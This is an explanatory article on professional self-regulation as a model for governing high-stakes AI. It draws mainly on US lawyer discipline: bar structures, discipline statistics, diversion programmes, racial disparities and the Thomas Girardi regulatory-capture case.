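# Professional self-regulation and the governance of high-stakes AI

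## What is professional self-regulation, and how could it govern AI?

In professional self-regulation, the members of an occupation set its entry requirements, write its conduct rules and discipline colleagues who break them, usually under powers that the state grants. Law and medicine are the familiar examples. A lawyer or doctor needs a licence to practise, and other lawyers or doctors have a large say in who gets one and who loses it.

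Professional self-regulation bears on artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. Licensed professionals already use AI in work where a mistake can lose someone a lawsuit or harm their health, so their regulators have to decide what careful use requires. Some reformers would go further and organise the people or companies that build AI as a profession, with licences that can be revoked. Much of the evidence comes from American lawyers, whose mistakes with AI have left a fuller public record than those of any other profession.

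### The bargain behind a licence

The usual reason for letting an occupation regulate itself is that outsiders cannot judge its work. Few clients, for example, can tell a sound contract from a flawed one until a dispute arises. Susskind and Susskind (2018), in *The Future of the Professions*, trace all professions back to this problem, that nobody can know everything, and describe the solution as a "grand bargain". Citizens and the state let a profession provide certain services, often exclusively, and in return the profession maintains its body of expertise. A longer statement of the bargain, which 2Civility's *Future Law* quotes from Susskind, requires members to keep their knowledge current, train newcomers, set and enforce standards for the quality of their work, and put clients' interests ahead of their own.

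The Susskinds do not think the professions are keeping their side of the bargain. They argue that most people cannot afford a first-rate professional and that the work is often opaque to the people who pay for it. They also quote George Bernard Shaw's line that professions are "conspiracies against the laity". Their complaint is mainly about price and access, but it also applies to policing, because a profession that rarely punishes its members still keeps the monopoly it received for promising to do so.

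### How the parts fit together for a US lawyer

Professional self-regulation works through entry requirements, conduct rules, discipline and malpractice liability, and lawyers in the United States are subject to all four.

To become a lawyer, an applicant normally needs a law degree and must pass a bar examination and an inquiry into character and fitness. *Lawyer Regulation for A New Century* (1992), a review of lawyer discipline by a commission of the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national association of lawyers, reports that courts introduced the examination and the inquiry after law schools multiplied in the nineteenth century and judges grew worried about their graduates. An ABA council that operates independently of the association accredits law schools, and each state's top court decides how much weight to give that accreditation. *Texas' chief justice-elect wants to bring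 back ABA accreditation* (Hill, 2026) reports that the Texas Supreme Court cut ties with the council in January 2026, largely in protest at a diversity standard that the council has since repealed. Florida's top court has also stopped relying on the council.

Lawyers' conduct rules start as a template from the American Bar Association. The association issued a Model Code in 1969, which the vast majority of jurisdictions adopted, and then spent six years from 1977 drafting the Model Rules of Professional Conduct that replaced it. The model rules bind lawyers only when a state's highest court adopts them, often with changes. The preamble to the Indiana Courts' *Indiana Rules of Professional Conduct*, in force since 2005, sets out duties broad enough to cover tools nobody had in mind at the time: lawyers should be competent, prompt and diligent, keep clients' confidences, and help to see that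 other lawyers follow the rules.

Discipline is a penalty on a lawyer's licence or record, and it usually begins with a complaint. The Practice's *After the Complaint* (2026), an article in a Harvard Law School magazine, describes the steps in Massachusetts. Intake staff review complaints first, and in 2025 they referred about 5 percent of 3,773 complaints for formal investigation. A lawyer with a clean record and a minor lapse may sign a diversion agreement, a contract to take a course or accept other help, and the matter then ends without discipline. In more serious cases, the Office of Bar Counsel files charges with a separate Board of Bar Overseers. The board appoints two lawyers and one layperson to hear witnesses, and the public can watch the hearing online. Across the states, penalties range from a private reprimand to disbarment.

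A client who loses money through a lawyer's negligence can sue for malpractice in the ordinary courts. The court measures the lawyer's conduct against the standard of care, the level of skill and caution below which conduct is negligent. Haupt notes in *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* that the profession's own practice sets this standard, which gives lawyers influence here too. Disciplinary authorities may stay out of such disputes. The State Bar of Arizona, for example, says in *What can't the State Bar investigate?* that it does not investigate malpractice. The main weakness of lawsuits as a check on lawyers is their cost. The American Bar Association's commission found that the time and expense made only large claims worth bringing.

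Judges can also fine a lawyer, or order the lawyer to pay the other side's fees, for misconduct in a case before them. These sanctions are separate from professional discipline and do not affect the lawyer's licence.

The Conference of Chief Justices describes a state's highest court as having ultimate authority over the legal profession. The structure below the court varies a good deal from state to state. In more than 20 states, including Mississippi, disciplinary counsel, the lawyers who investigate and prosecute complaints, work within the bar association. According to The Practice, Colorado's counsel work within the state supreme court and New York's within a division of the appellate courts.

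The word "bar" adds to the confusion because it usually means the body that licenses and disciplines lawyers in a state, but some bar associations are only membership groups. In July 2026 the New York State Bar Association (2026) published a notice explaining that it is voluntary and neither licenses nor disciplines anyone. The American Bar Association cannot take away a lawyer's licence either. Through its *Lawyer and Judicial Discipline System Consultations* programme, it reviews a state's disciplinary system only when invited and reports confidentially to the court or agency that asked.

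The American Bar Association's commission thought lawyer discipline counted as self-regulation only where elected bar officials control it, and it wanted courts to take over that control. Critics answered that judges are lawyers too. In the ordinary, broader sense of the term, both systems are self-regulation, because lawyers draft the rules, usually outnumber laypeople on the panels that hear cases, and make the final decisions as judges.

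### From voluntary codes to independent regulators

Arguments about self-regulation often go wrong because people use the word for very different things. Ogus (1997), surveying the economic literature in *Self-Regulation*, separates the question of how free a self-regulatory body is from government from that of how much legal force its rules have. Chellew and Kingsford Smith, in *Regulatory structures*, add that current systems tend to mix several types, including "co-regulation", in which legislation gives a professional association a formal role.

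The options form a rough scale. The loosest is a voluntary code, which members can ignore with no penalty worse than embarrassment or expulsion from an association. In the middle, the state gives the occupation real powers over licences but keeps a backstop, an outside authority such as a court or agency that can act when the self-regulator does not. Most US lawyer regulation works this way. Further along is the independent regulator. The occupation does not control its governing body, though some members of the occupation may sit on it.

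Self-regulation seems to depend heavily on the threat of public intervention. Ogus cites research on advertising and commodity exchanges in which self-regulators became aggressive only when they thought public agencies might step in. He also warns that self-regulators may not believe the threat, in which case it has little effect.

Where a problem belongs on the scale depends partly on the stakes. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Factors in determining regulatory form* summarises Australian government guidance, which treats self-regulation as feasible for low-risk problems with no major public health or safety concern and points towards direct government regulation when the risk or impact is high. This is a rule of thumb for officials and doesn't prove that self-regulation fails in dangerous fields. Medicine is dangerous, and doctors have long helped to govern it. Still, anyone who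 proposes self-regulation for high-stakes AI is arguing against the default advice.

### Why let a profession regulate at all?

The first argument for profession-led oversight is that practitioners know the work. In Ogus's account, they can therefore write standards and spot violations more cheaply than officials can, and people tend to be more open with a regulator they trust. Their rules are also less formal than legislation and so quicker to amend, which should help with a technology that changes every few months. Members, rather than taxpayers, usually pay for the system. Lawyers also argue that self-regulation protects liberty. According to the preamble in the Indiana Courts' rules, a profession can more readily challenge abuses of legal authority if its members do not depend on the government for the right to practise.

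The same features that make a profession a knowledgeable regulator also give it an interest in going easy on its members and keeping competitors out. An industry normally has to work to achieve regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves those it regulates instead of the public. Ogus quotes the economist John Kay's remark that under self-regulation, capture "is there from the outset".

Independence from politicians is also less secure than the theory suggests. In March 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) proposed a rule to review bar complaints against its own lawyers before those lawyers could take part in a state investigation. Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Pushes to Sideline State Bar Ethics Investigations* (2026) described it as an attempt to halt state proceedings in the meantime. The National Organization of Bar Counsel (NOBC 2026), whose members come from more than 60 disciplinary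 agencies, called the plan unprecedented and an unlawful intrusion on state authority. Control by courts does not fully protect against politics either, at least where voters choose the judges. Hill reports that Texas may return to its old law school accreditor because four Democrats won seats on the state's top court in November 2026.

### Two proposals for AI

One proposal is to have existing professions oversee their members' use of AI, which would require no new institution. A lawyer who files a brief with a hallucinated citation (a case or quotation that an AI system made up) violates existing duties of competence, and a licensing body is already in place to hear the complaint. In November 2026, the Justice Department's internal ethics office disclosed that it had referred two department lawyers for possible bar discipline over their use of AI, according to ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers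 face potential discipline over AI use* (2026).

This approach depends on having a responsible human. Haupt argues that little changes so long as a licensed professional supervises the system, although a professional who does not understand the technology cannot supervise it properly. If AI gives advice unsupervised, she thinks the system itself should need a licence before it can do so. Discipline would work poorly in that case, because the threat of suspension may make a lawyer more careful but gives a machine no reason to change its behaviour. Disciplining the programmers for a particular piece of bad advice also makes less sense the more independently the system learns and operates.

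The other proposal is to organise AI developers as a profession. Engineers might need a licence and answer to a disciplinary board, or the professional duties might fall on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Almost all the institutions for this would have to be built. Haupt notes that professional ethics codes have faced legal challenges as restraints on trade, and that codes of AI ethics are hard to enforce without a firm mechanism behind them.

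Another difficulty is that professional self-regulation developed around clients, who choose their lawyer or doctor and can complain about the service. Much of the harm people fear from frontier models would fall on those who never hired the developer. Ogus records an old legal objection that self-regulation is hardest to tolerate when its rules affect third parties, and that objection has some force for frontier AI.

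### Five tests and a simple sum

Whether either proposal could work comes down to five questions.

1. Does the system detect misconduct?
2. Does it punish the misconduct it detects?
3. Does it act in time to prevent harm?
4. Does it stay independent of the members it oversees?
5. Does it reach the people who make the decisions?

Most of these worries are old. The American Bar Association's commission reported in 1992 that the public saw lawyer discipline as "too slow, too secret, too soft, and too self-regulated". Slowness, softness and self-regulation match the questions about timing, punishment and independence. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check any of these, including detection. The question about reach gets less attention in law, where the lawyer who signs a filing is usually the person to blame. In an AI company, the engineer who trains a model may have no say over whether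 the company releases it.

Detection and punishment also determine how well a system deters. David Atkins, who spent 35 years defending lawyers in disciplinary cases, told The Practice that deterrence is one purpose of discipline, and the basic economics fit on one line:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of punishment once detected × severity

Suppose a lawyer is tempted to file a brief without checking the citations an AI system supplied. As illustrative figures, say there is a 10 percent chance that someone notices an invented case, a 20 percent chance that the lawyer is then punished, and the punishment would cost the lawyer $50,000. The expected penalty is 0.10 × 0.20 × $50,000, or $1,000. If checking the citations would take $1,500 worth of the lawyer's time, a lawyer who cared only about money would skip it. Doubling any one of the three factors would raise the expected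 penalty to $2,000, making it cheaper to check.

This calculation is only a starting point, because real lawyers also care about their clients and reputations, and few know the true odds. But it shows why a severe maximum penalty can still be a weak deterrent. If a system fails the test of reach, so that the executive who decides to release an unsafe model holds no licence, the chance of professional punishment is zero, and so is the expected penalty, however harsh the rules are.

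## How often do bars punish misconduct?

In a typical year, American bars publicly discipline two to four lawyers in every thousand, and the great majority of complaints end with no penalty. Such figures show at what point cases drop out and which lawyers end up with a record. They can't prove on their own that bars are lenient, as critics conclude from them, because nobody knows how many lawyers deserve punishment.

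### The national count

Each state disciplines its own lawyers, and the only national figures come from a survey of 56 disciplinary agencies by the American Bar Association's Center for Professional Responsibility. Not every agency answers every year. The *ABA Profile of the Legal Profession* (2020) reports that in 2018, agencies in 45 states and the District of Columbia received 83,073 complaints and publicly disciplined 2,872 lawyers. That was 0.23 percent of the active lawyers in those places, or about 3.5 lawyers for every 100 complaints. The figures exclude California, which has more lawyers than any state except New York, as well as Connecticut, Mississippi, South Dakota, West Virginia and part of New York.

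Suspension was the most common penalty in 2018, with 1,374 lawyers, while 631 lost their licences. Another 339 went on probation and 1,007 received a reprimand or something similar. (These add up to more than 2,872, presumably because some lawyers received more than one penalty.)

Between 1998 and 2018, the share of lawyers disciplined each year stayed between 0.22 and 0.38 percent. States disbarred 0.07 to 0.08 percent of active lawyers a year from 1998 to 2004, and 0.05 to 0.06 percent from 2012 to 2018. Any trend is uncertain because the list of participating states changed. The Federalist Society's *Profile of the Legal Profession*, which summarises the association's 2022 edition, gives 2,308 lawyers disciplined in 2019, about 0.2 percent. The drop from 2,872 the year before could mean less discipline or just fewer states replying.

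Bars also discipline some lawyers privately. LawNext (2005), a legal news site, reported that the association's survey for 2003 counted 3,725 lawyers with public sanctions and another 2,495 with private ones. Private sanctions made up 40 percent of the total that year, and a client looking up a lawyer's record would not have found them.

Complaints that bars are too lenient are much older than these statistics. In 1970 an American Bar Association committee under Tom Clark, a retired Supreme Court justice, called lawyer discipline a "scandalous situation" and found that in many places it hardly existed. The public was still dissatisfied two decades later, around the time of the *McKay Report*, the 1992 review by a commission that the association had created in February 1989.

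### California's cases, stage by stage

California publishes enough detail to follow complaints through the system. The State Bar's Office of Chief Trial Counsel investigates them and files charges in the State Bar Court, which specialises in lawyer discipline. The state's Supreme Court makes the final decision on discipline. The State Bar of California's *Annual Discipline Report, Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) covers the twelve months to June 30, 2025.

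| Stage | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cases opened, all types | 21,205 |
| Cases closed through diversion | 745 |
| Cases filed in the State Bar Court (main case types) | 330 |
| Lawyers disciplined | 154 |
| Lawyers disbarred (among the 154) | 69 |

The 154 disciplined lawyers amount to 0.7 percent of the 21,205 cases, or about seven for every thousand. This figure is rough because some of the cases were not about lawyers. The total includes 1,246 cases of unauthorised practice, some of them against people who never had a licence, and a miscellaneous group that includes inquiries into the character of applicants. Leaving out both groups raises the rate only to 0.8 percent.

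The figures in the table also do not cover a single set of cases. A case that reaches the State Bar Court has usually been open for about two years, so most of the 154 lawyers probably faced older complaints. Dividing the 154 lawyers by the 17,360 cases the State Bar opened two years earlier gives 0.9 percent.

Several cases can also concern the same lawyer. Someone who complains may care more about the share of cases that end in discipline. From fiscal year 2020 to 2025, the State Bar received 94,508 cases of the main types, which exclude unauthorised practice and criminal convictions, and closed 2,234 with discipline, equal to 2.4 percent of the number received. Pooling six years gives a better estimate because it reduces the distortion from cases that start in one year and finish in another. The percentage counts each complaint separately, even when a lawyer had several.

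Discipline is rarer still as a share of the whole profession. The State Bar of California counts 278,430 licensed lawyers, so it disciplined about one in 1,800 during the year, or 0.06 percent, and disbarred about one in 4,000. The national rate for 2018 was roughly four times as high, even though it left out private penalties and California's 154 includes private reprovals (formal rebukes). Part of the gap may exist because the national survey counts only active lawyers. But California's rate would still be only about 0.09 percent if measured against the 168,569 active lawyers living in the state at the end of 2019, by the American Bar Association's count.

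In its summary of the year, the State Bar of California reports 138 disciplined lawyers instead of 154. The difference of 16 matches the number of reprovals, the mildest penalty, so the summary seems to leave them out.

Prosecutors in California close nearly all cases before a judge sees them. In fiscal year 2025 they closed 18,642 cases of the main types, 89 percent of them with no action, and filed 330 in court. The court closed 345 cases in the same period and imposed discipline in 292, or 85 percent. A lawyer who faces charges will therefore probably be disciplined, and the penalty is often severe. Of the 154 lawyers disciplined, 45 percent lost their licences, compared with 22 percent in the national figures for 2018.

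Discipline has also become less likely. The State Bar of California disciplined 243 lawyers in fiscal year 2023, 229 in 2024 and 154 in 2025, while complaints rose by 29 percent over that period.

### Diversion and delay

One possible reason for the fall is the growth of diversion. California began a pilot in October 2023 and expanded it in January 2025. Of the 745 cases diverted in fiscal year 2025, 426 ended in agreements and 319 in warning letters. The State Bar typically monitors a lawyer for 270 days and reopens the complaint if the lawyer fails to meet the conditions. During the year, 558 lawyers completed the programme, and by year-end 21 had failed. These figures don't measure whether lawyers behave better afterwards.

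The programme is meant for minor misconduct by lawyers who pose little risk to clients. Since January 2025, staff have disregarded discipline more than ten years old when deciding who is eligible. The list of eligible misconduct has also grown since then to include failing to pay court reporters, some second drink-driving offences, and breaches of client confidentiality that involve no bad faith, gross negligence or harm. That last category could plausibly cover a lawyer who pastes a client's details into a chatbot. Massachusetts requires a clean record. David Kluft, an assistant bar counsel there, told The Practice that his office would never use such a programme where a consumer had been harmed.

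There is a reasonable case for diversion. A lawyer who keeps untidy accounts may need a bookkeeping course more than a reprimand, and the State Bar of California argues that education and warnings deter repeat offences. In a 2023 paper cited by The Practice, Leslie Levin and Susan Saab Fortney counted diversion programmes in 35 jurisdictions and argued that the more successful ones fit the remedy to the misconduct. But California also uses diversion to save money, and its guidelines favour diverting cases at intake, where the savings are greatest. State law also requires the State Bar to aim for a 15 percent staff vacancy rate by April 2027, and a regulator that is short of staff has a reason to call misconduct minor.

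Diversion probably can't explain the whole fall in discipline. Reprovals dropped from 45 to 16 between fiscal years 2023 and 2025, as one would expect if minor cases were being diverted. But probation terms with an actual suspension also dropped, from 91 to 58, and lawyers who deserve suspension should not qualify for a programme aimed at small lapses. Some of the suspension cases may be taking longer.

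In California, cases take longer than they used to. For cases filed in the State Bar Court, the average processing time rose from 517 days in fiscal year 2020 to 757 in 2025. These figures appear to cover only the time until prosecutors file charges, so any trial and appeal would add to them. Cases that ended without discipline or charges took 131 days on average. The State Bar of California says its effort to clear old cases may raise the averages for a while, since an old case's full age counts toward the average once it is filed or closed. That may explain part of the latest rise, though the increase has gone on for six years.

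Serious cases can take far longer than the average. In 2016 the State Bar charged Drexel Bradshaw, a lawyer who managed an elderly client's assets as her trustee, over about $150,000 in repairs to her home. He had given the work to a construction company that he set up and controlled. A trial judge recommended disbarment, an appeal panel cleared him in 2018, and the Supreme Court sent the case back. In 2023 the panel recommended a six-month suspension, but the Supreme Court ordered his disbarment in July 2025, nine years after the charges.

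### Washington and Massachusetts

California's system is unusually large, so smaller states are a useful check. The Washington State Bar Association's *2025 Snapshot > WSBA Discipline System Annual Report* counts 41,375 licensed lawyers, 2,228 new grievances and 45 lawyers disciplined. The penalties included 18 suspensions and seven disbarments, and another six lawyers resigned instead of facing discipline. The Washington State Bar Association's *2024 Snapshot* (2025) reports a similar total for the previous year, with 50 lawyers disciplined.

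| | Complaints or cases | Lawyers disciplined | Disciplined per 100 cases | Share of lawyers disciplined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 states and DC, 2018 | 83,073 | 2,872 (public only) | 3.5 | 0.23% of active lawyers |
| California, fiscal year 2025 | 21,205 | 154 | 0.7 | 0.06% of licensed lawyers |
| Washington, 2025 | 2,228 | 45 | 2.0 | 0.11% of licensed lawyers |

Washington disciplined about twice as large a share of its lawyers as California. The number of complaints does not explain the difference, since Washington opened 5.4 grievances per 100 licensed lawyers and California received 6.3 complaints. The national survey for 2018 works out to 6.6 per 100 active lawyers. The two states do handle complaints differently. Washington diverted only four matters in 2025, fewer than one for every ten lawyers it disciplined, whereas California diverted nearly five cases for every lawyer it disciplined.

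Massachusetts illustrates how hard such comparisons are. Its intake staff referred 5 percent of complaints, or roughly 190, for investigation in 2025, but an investigation may end with no penalty. Intake staff in different states also resolve different kinds of problem informally. Washington separately settled 88 disputes about lawyers who had stopped communicating and 28 about client files. Humiston, who worked in Minnesota's disciplinary office, wrote in *How do Minnesota's attorney discipline numbers compare?* (2017) that no two systems are identical, though she still compared Minnesota's numbers with those of Wisconsin and Colorado.

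### What a low rate proves

A low rate of discipline is compatible with very different amounts of misconduct. If 300 California lawyers a year did something that deserved discipline, the State Bar, with 154 disciplined, would be punishing about half of them, which most people would call strict. If 3,000 did, it would be punishing about one in twenty. The published statistics would be the same in both cases, and bars have no good way to count misconduct that nobody reports.

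Many complaints allege nothing that a bar could punish. In the 2003 survey that LawNext reported, agencies summarily dismissed more than 62,000 complaints because the facts alleged would not amount to misconduct or because the agency had no jurisdiction. They dismissed another 45,000 after investigating. Legal Ethics Texas' *Ethics Question of the Month December 2024* (2024) explains that in Texas, a grievance that alleges no misconduct on its face counts as an "inquiry". Some complaints come from people on the other side of a case, who have their own reasons for wanting the lawyer in trouble. Others come from confusion. Melissa Scott, general counsel of the Mississippi Bar, told The Practice that clients sometimes don't understand what their lawyer is telling them.

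For these reasons, the fact that 98 percent of California cases end without discipline does not mean that 98 percent of guilty lawyers go free. However, the regulator's own staff decide whether a complaint alleges a violation. California's State Auditor has faulted the State Bar for closing cases that needed more work, and the Los Angeles lawyer Thomas Girardi stole from clients for years while complaints against him led to no discipline.

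Complaints also leave out bad work that clients cannot recognise. Clients can tell when a lawyer stops returning calls, and in Mississippi 23 percent of complaints in 2024–2025 were about communication and 12 percent about neglect. But a client may never find out that a lawyer overlooked a winning argument, so the chance of punishment for that kind of incompetence is probably well below what the complaint figures imply.

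California banks must notify the State Bar whenever a trust account, in which a lawyer holds clients' money, lacks the funds to cover a payment. Over the six years to June 2025, the State Bar received 6,944 of these reports and imposed discipline in 320 cases, or 4.6 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for ordinary complaints. Many of the overdrafts were presumably bookkeeping slips, but a bank record is easier to prove than a client's account of a conversation. The reports also reach the State Bar whether or not the client suspects anything, whereas no similar system reports poor legal advice.

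The differences between states are better evidence about regulators than any single rate. In 2018 Nevada publicly disciplined 0.78 percent of its active lawyers, while Delaware and Oklahoma disciplined 0.09 percent. Nevada's lawyers are unlikely to have behaved nearly nine times as badly. David Atkins, the former defence lawyer, told The Practice that states differ widely in culture and attitude towards discipline, and that budgets explain some of the difference. In the American Bar Association's survey for 2023, spending on discipline ranged from more than $400 per lawyer in California and Hawaii to less than $100 in Ohio and South Dakota. But spending doesn't fully explain the differences, since California is among the biggest spenders and disciplines a small share of its lawyers.

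In the year to June 2025, the number of lawyers disciplined in California fell by about a third, from 229 to 154, while complaints hit a record. Lawyers' conduct is unlikely to have improved that much in a year, so a discipline rate measures the regulator's choices and capacity at least as much as it measures conduct. It is therefore a poor guide to whether lawyers use AI carefully. Also, none of the 15 sets of tables that California's report must contain is about AI.

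### Who gets disciplined

Discipline is uneven across the profession. Law360's *The Bar's Unasked Question About Race and Atty Discipline* describes a study of racial disparities that the State Bar of California published in 2019. Between 1990 and 2009, 46 percent of Black lawyers had at least one complaint against them, compared with 32 percent of white lawyers. The gap was proportionally wider among lawyers with ten or more complaints: 12 percent of Black men had that many, compared with 4 percent of white men and 1 percent of Asian women.

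The study linked the higher rates of probation and disbarment among Black lawyers to this difference in complaints. A lawyer with more complaints is more likely to face an investigation, and previous discipline counts against the lawyer in later cases. The study also linked the higher rates to whether lawyers had defence counsel. It could not explain why Black men drew more complaints. So a regulator could apply the same rules to every complaint and still pass on bias from the people who complain.

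California tried to weaken that effect in 2020 by hiding closed complaints that were more than five years old and had not led to discipline. A follow-up study, published by the State Bar of California in fiscal year 2025, found that investigation rates then fell for every group, though Black and Latino men were still investigated more often than white men. Racial gaps in disbarment nearly disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual lawyers, but Black and Latino men remained more likely to receive probation. Under another 2020 policy, lawyers at risk of discipline received notices about the benefits of hiring counsel. The notices made little difference to how many lawyers hired counsel, even though those with counsel tended to receive milder outcomes.

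The latest yearly figures are less clear because the groups are small. Black lawyers made up 3 percent of both active and disciplined lawyers in fiscal year 2025, but only four were disciplined. Hispanic and Latino lawyers were 6 percent of active lawyers and 14 percent of those disciplined. The gender gap involves larger numbers. Men were 54 percent of active lawyers, 64 percent of those with a complaint and 77 percent of those disciplined.

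Race is correlated with the kind of practice a lawyer has. The Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Reimagining Attorney Discipline* cites a 1988 study in New Mexico which found that Hispanic lawyers were more likely to work alone or in small firms and were disciplined at twice the rate of others. Small practices do more criminal, family and personal injury work, which attracts more complaints. Wealthy clients are more likely to sue a lawyer or negotiate than to complain to the bar, so a large firm can make costly mistakes without getting a disciplinary record.

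Bias at the investigation stage seems to explain less of the gap between small and large firms. California's follow-up study found that investigation rates averaged about 35 percent across sectors and firm sizes and were only slightly higher for solo practitioners, in-house lawyers and smaller firms.

Discipline also pushes lawyers into solo practice. Research by Kyle Rozema, described in The Practice, found that disciplined lawyers often leave law firms to work alone or in small groups, where fewer colleagues see what they do. They are also more likely to have clients who know less about legal practice and are less likely to notice if the lawyer fails a client again.

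## Do lawyers' regulators protect lawyers?

A regulator run by lawyers can protect lawyers even if nobody takes a bribe. Such a regulator would likely be lenient with its own members and harsh with outsiders who compete with them. There is good evidence of both in American licensing, although some of the leniency in California, the best-documented state, may have come from a rush to close cases.

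### How capture works without bribes

Regulatory capture in a profession can start with who sits on the board. Seven of the State Bar of California's 13 trustees are lawyers. Lawyers know what it is like to deal with an unreasonable client, but few have had to chase a lawyer for their own settlement money. Members' fees usually pay for enforcement, so hiring more investigators means raising fees for the members they investigate. Many of the staff who decide whether to drop a complaint are also lawyers, with friends in practice and perhaps plans to return to it.

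A board of practicing lawyers will probably worry more about cheaper competitors than about dishonest colleagues. A cheaper competitor takes business from many lawyers at once, while a dishonest lawyer mostly hurts their own clients. Lawyers still have reasons to be strict with dishonest colleagues, since a thief in the profession makes clients wary of everyone in it.

Practitioners control most American licensing boards. In *Foxes at the Henhouse*, Allensworth (2017) found that the law requires 1,515 of the 1,790 state occupational licensing boards, or 85 percent, to have a majority of current licence holders. Their control often goes further in practice, because some boards don't let public members vote and others leave the public's seats empty for long periods. Allensworth didn't count state bars, but in Legal Talk Network's *The Licensing Racket Takes Aim at Professional Licensing in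 America* (2025), she described lawyers as having "an even more self-regulatory system" than other professions, whose boards at least work under a law the legislature wrote.

Those figures show only that practitioners have the opportunity to favour their own. In *The Licensing Racket*, which draws on hundreds of hours of interviews with board members and applicants, Allensworth argues that boards use that opportunity to shield insiders from competition and overlook unethical behaviour. *Book Review*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, repeats some of her cases. One medical board gave a doctor his licence back after he had sold controlled substances from his home. A nursing board chose not to discipline a nurse whose prescriptions would have required one patient to take 51 pills a day. Such cases can't show how common leniency is, and Allensworth also found that boards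 willing to discipline people often lack the resources to investigate them.

### Thomas Girardi

Thomas Girardi joined the California bar in 1965 and became one of the state's leading plaintiffs' lawyers, winning hundreds of millions of dollars in settlements and judgments. He raised money for politicians and reportedly advised several governors on choosing judges. The State Bar opened 205 disciplinary matters about him over 40 years. By January 2021 it had received 130 complaints, and none had led to public discipline.

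The fullest account of how this happened is Halpern May Ybarra Gelberg's *Independent Investigation for the State Bar of California* (2023), known as the May report after the lawyer who led it. Dozens of the complaints alleged that Girardi had stolen or mishandled clients' money, and several followed the same pattern. Girardi settled a case, received the money and did not pass it on, even after repeated requests. The client complained to the State Bar, Girardi paid, the client withdrew the complaint, and the State Bar closed the case. The same thing happened with lawyers who had worked with him and sought their share of the fees.

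In 2021 the State Bar hired an outside lawyer, Alyse Lazar, to look for signs of improper influence in the case files. Fifteen files were missing, and she found none in the other 115. The State Bar's trustees then commissioned the May report to look beyond the files. The investigators interviewed 74 people, issued 23 subpoenas and collected more than 950,000 documents, including financial records from Girardi's bankrupt firm, Girardi Keese. They concluded that his connections had "more likely than not" affected how the State Bar handled complaints against him. At least nine employees or board members had ties to him, or accepted meals, travel or other benefits from him, while serving there.

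Thomas Layton, a State Bar investigator, was the closest to Girardi, who was godfather to Layton's daughter. While Layton worked at the State Bar, Girardi's firm paid more than $600,000 to him, his wife and a business they ran. It also leased him cars, gave him a credit card and employed two of his children. Halpern May Ybarra Gelberg found no evidence that Layton decided any case against Girardi, but found signs that he helped Girardi in other ways. One witness who had threatened to report Girardi was invited to dinner, found Layton there too, and took the evening as an attempt at intimidation.

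Other employees did handle Girardi's cases. Murray Greenberg, a State Bar prosecutor who attended Girardi's parties and apparently accepted concert tickets from him, was involved in closing several cases. Two months after retiring, he signed a declaration that the firm's use of client funds had been "totally appropriate". John Noonen, an investigator whose daughter had worked at the firm, handled two cases that ended for lack of evidence, but an auditor later found that nobody had properly investigated either one. In all, employees with conflicts of interest closed eight cases against Girardi.

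The problems also involved senior managers. Joseph Dunn, the State Bar's executive director from 2010 to 2014, appears to have flown on Girardi's private plane at least five times while in office. He was involved in dismissing four senior lawyers from the prosecutors' office, two of whom were pressing for charges against Girardi. Dunn admitted some involvement but called it ministerial at most. His deputy, Robert Hawley, secretly wrote case analyses for outside lawyers whom the State Bar had brought in because its own staff had conflicts. One of those cases was against Girardi, though the investigators found no evidence that any tie to Girardi influenced Hawley's advice.

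Events outside the State Bar ended Girardi's career. In December 2020 Edelson, a law firm that had worked with his on lawsuits over the 2018 Lion Air crash, sued him, accusing him of embezzling clients' settlements. A federal judge in Illinois held him in contempt and froze his assets. The State Bar filed charges in March 2021, Girardi did not respond, and the California Supreme Court disbarred him in June 2022. Federal prosecutors announced indictments in February 2023. A Los Angeles jury convicted him of wire fraud in August 2024, and in June 2025 a judge sentenced him to just over seven years in prison.

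The payments to Layton were cruder than the process capture theory describes, in which regulators gradually come to sympathize with those they regulate, and few lawyers could afford to make similar payments. Weak conflict-of-interest rules are more likely to be a problem elsewhere. The State Bar's policies did not explicitly prohibit staff from accepting gifts from the lawyers they regulated, and many employees told the investigators that they had received no training on conflicts of interest.

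### The 2022 audit

The State Bar was also lenient towards lawyers who had no friends like Girardi's, so such friendships can't fully explain its leniency. California's legislature ordered an audit of the whole discipline system because the State Bar had failed for decades to act against Girardi. For *The State Bar of California's Attorney Discipline Process* (2022), the California State Auditor analysed data on more than 221,000 cases that the State Bar closed between January 2010 and November 2021, and read a selection of files.

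Over that period the State Bar closed 22,600 cases, or 10 percent, through nonpublic measures such as warning letters, and 11,200, or 5 percent, through public discipline. More than 700 lawyers each had at least four cases that ended privately. The auditors looked closely at five of these lawyers and tested how staff handled withdrawn complaints and conflicts of interest.

| Files the auditors read | Problem | Files with the problem |
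|---|---|---|
| 42 cases against five lawyers with repeated private outcomes | Staff wrongly closed the case with a nonpublic measure | 13 |
| 33 cases where the complainant had withdrawn or settled | Evidence of misconduct existed, but staff closed the case | 7 |
| 30 cases checked for conflicts of interest | Staff left no record of considering conflicts | 11 |

These samples are small, and the auditors chose the five lawyers from a group with repeated private outcomes. The 13 wrongly closed cases are therefore weak evidence of how often the State Bar made the same mistake with other lawyers.

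One lawyer drew 165 complaints between 2014 and 2021 and received no discipline. Many clients said the lawyer had not handed over their files or settlement money. Over 16 years, the State Bar used nonpublic measures in 28 cases against this lawyer, including 11 letters directing the lawyer to return client files. A State Bar legal adviser thought the complaints reflected poor office management and suggested education. That explanation is hard to accept because the lawyer had also offered to pay a complainant to withdraw.

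Delay also hurt clients in another case. The State Bar received more than ten complaints about a lawyer's late settlement payments before it decided to examine the lawyer's bank records, and then took another six months to do so. The records showed that the lawyer had taken nearly $41,000 from several clients.

It is less clear whether private warnings work worse than public penalties. A State Bar study cited by the California State Auditor found that nearly 26 percent of lawyers who received a warning letter in 2019 were under investigation over a new complaint within two years, but that many lawyers also faced new investigations after formal discipline. Comparing the later records of warned and suspended lawyers would not settle the question, because the two groups have usually done different things.

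The audit supports a less sinister explanation than capture for much of this leniency. The auditors thought the State Bar was trying to close cases quickly because it had been criticized for delays, including by their own office, which raised concerns about the backlog in 2019 and 2021. The cause matters for reform because more staff might help if the problem is haste, but sympathy for lawyers calls for different people in charge.

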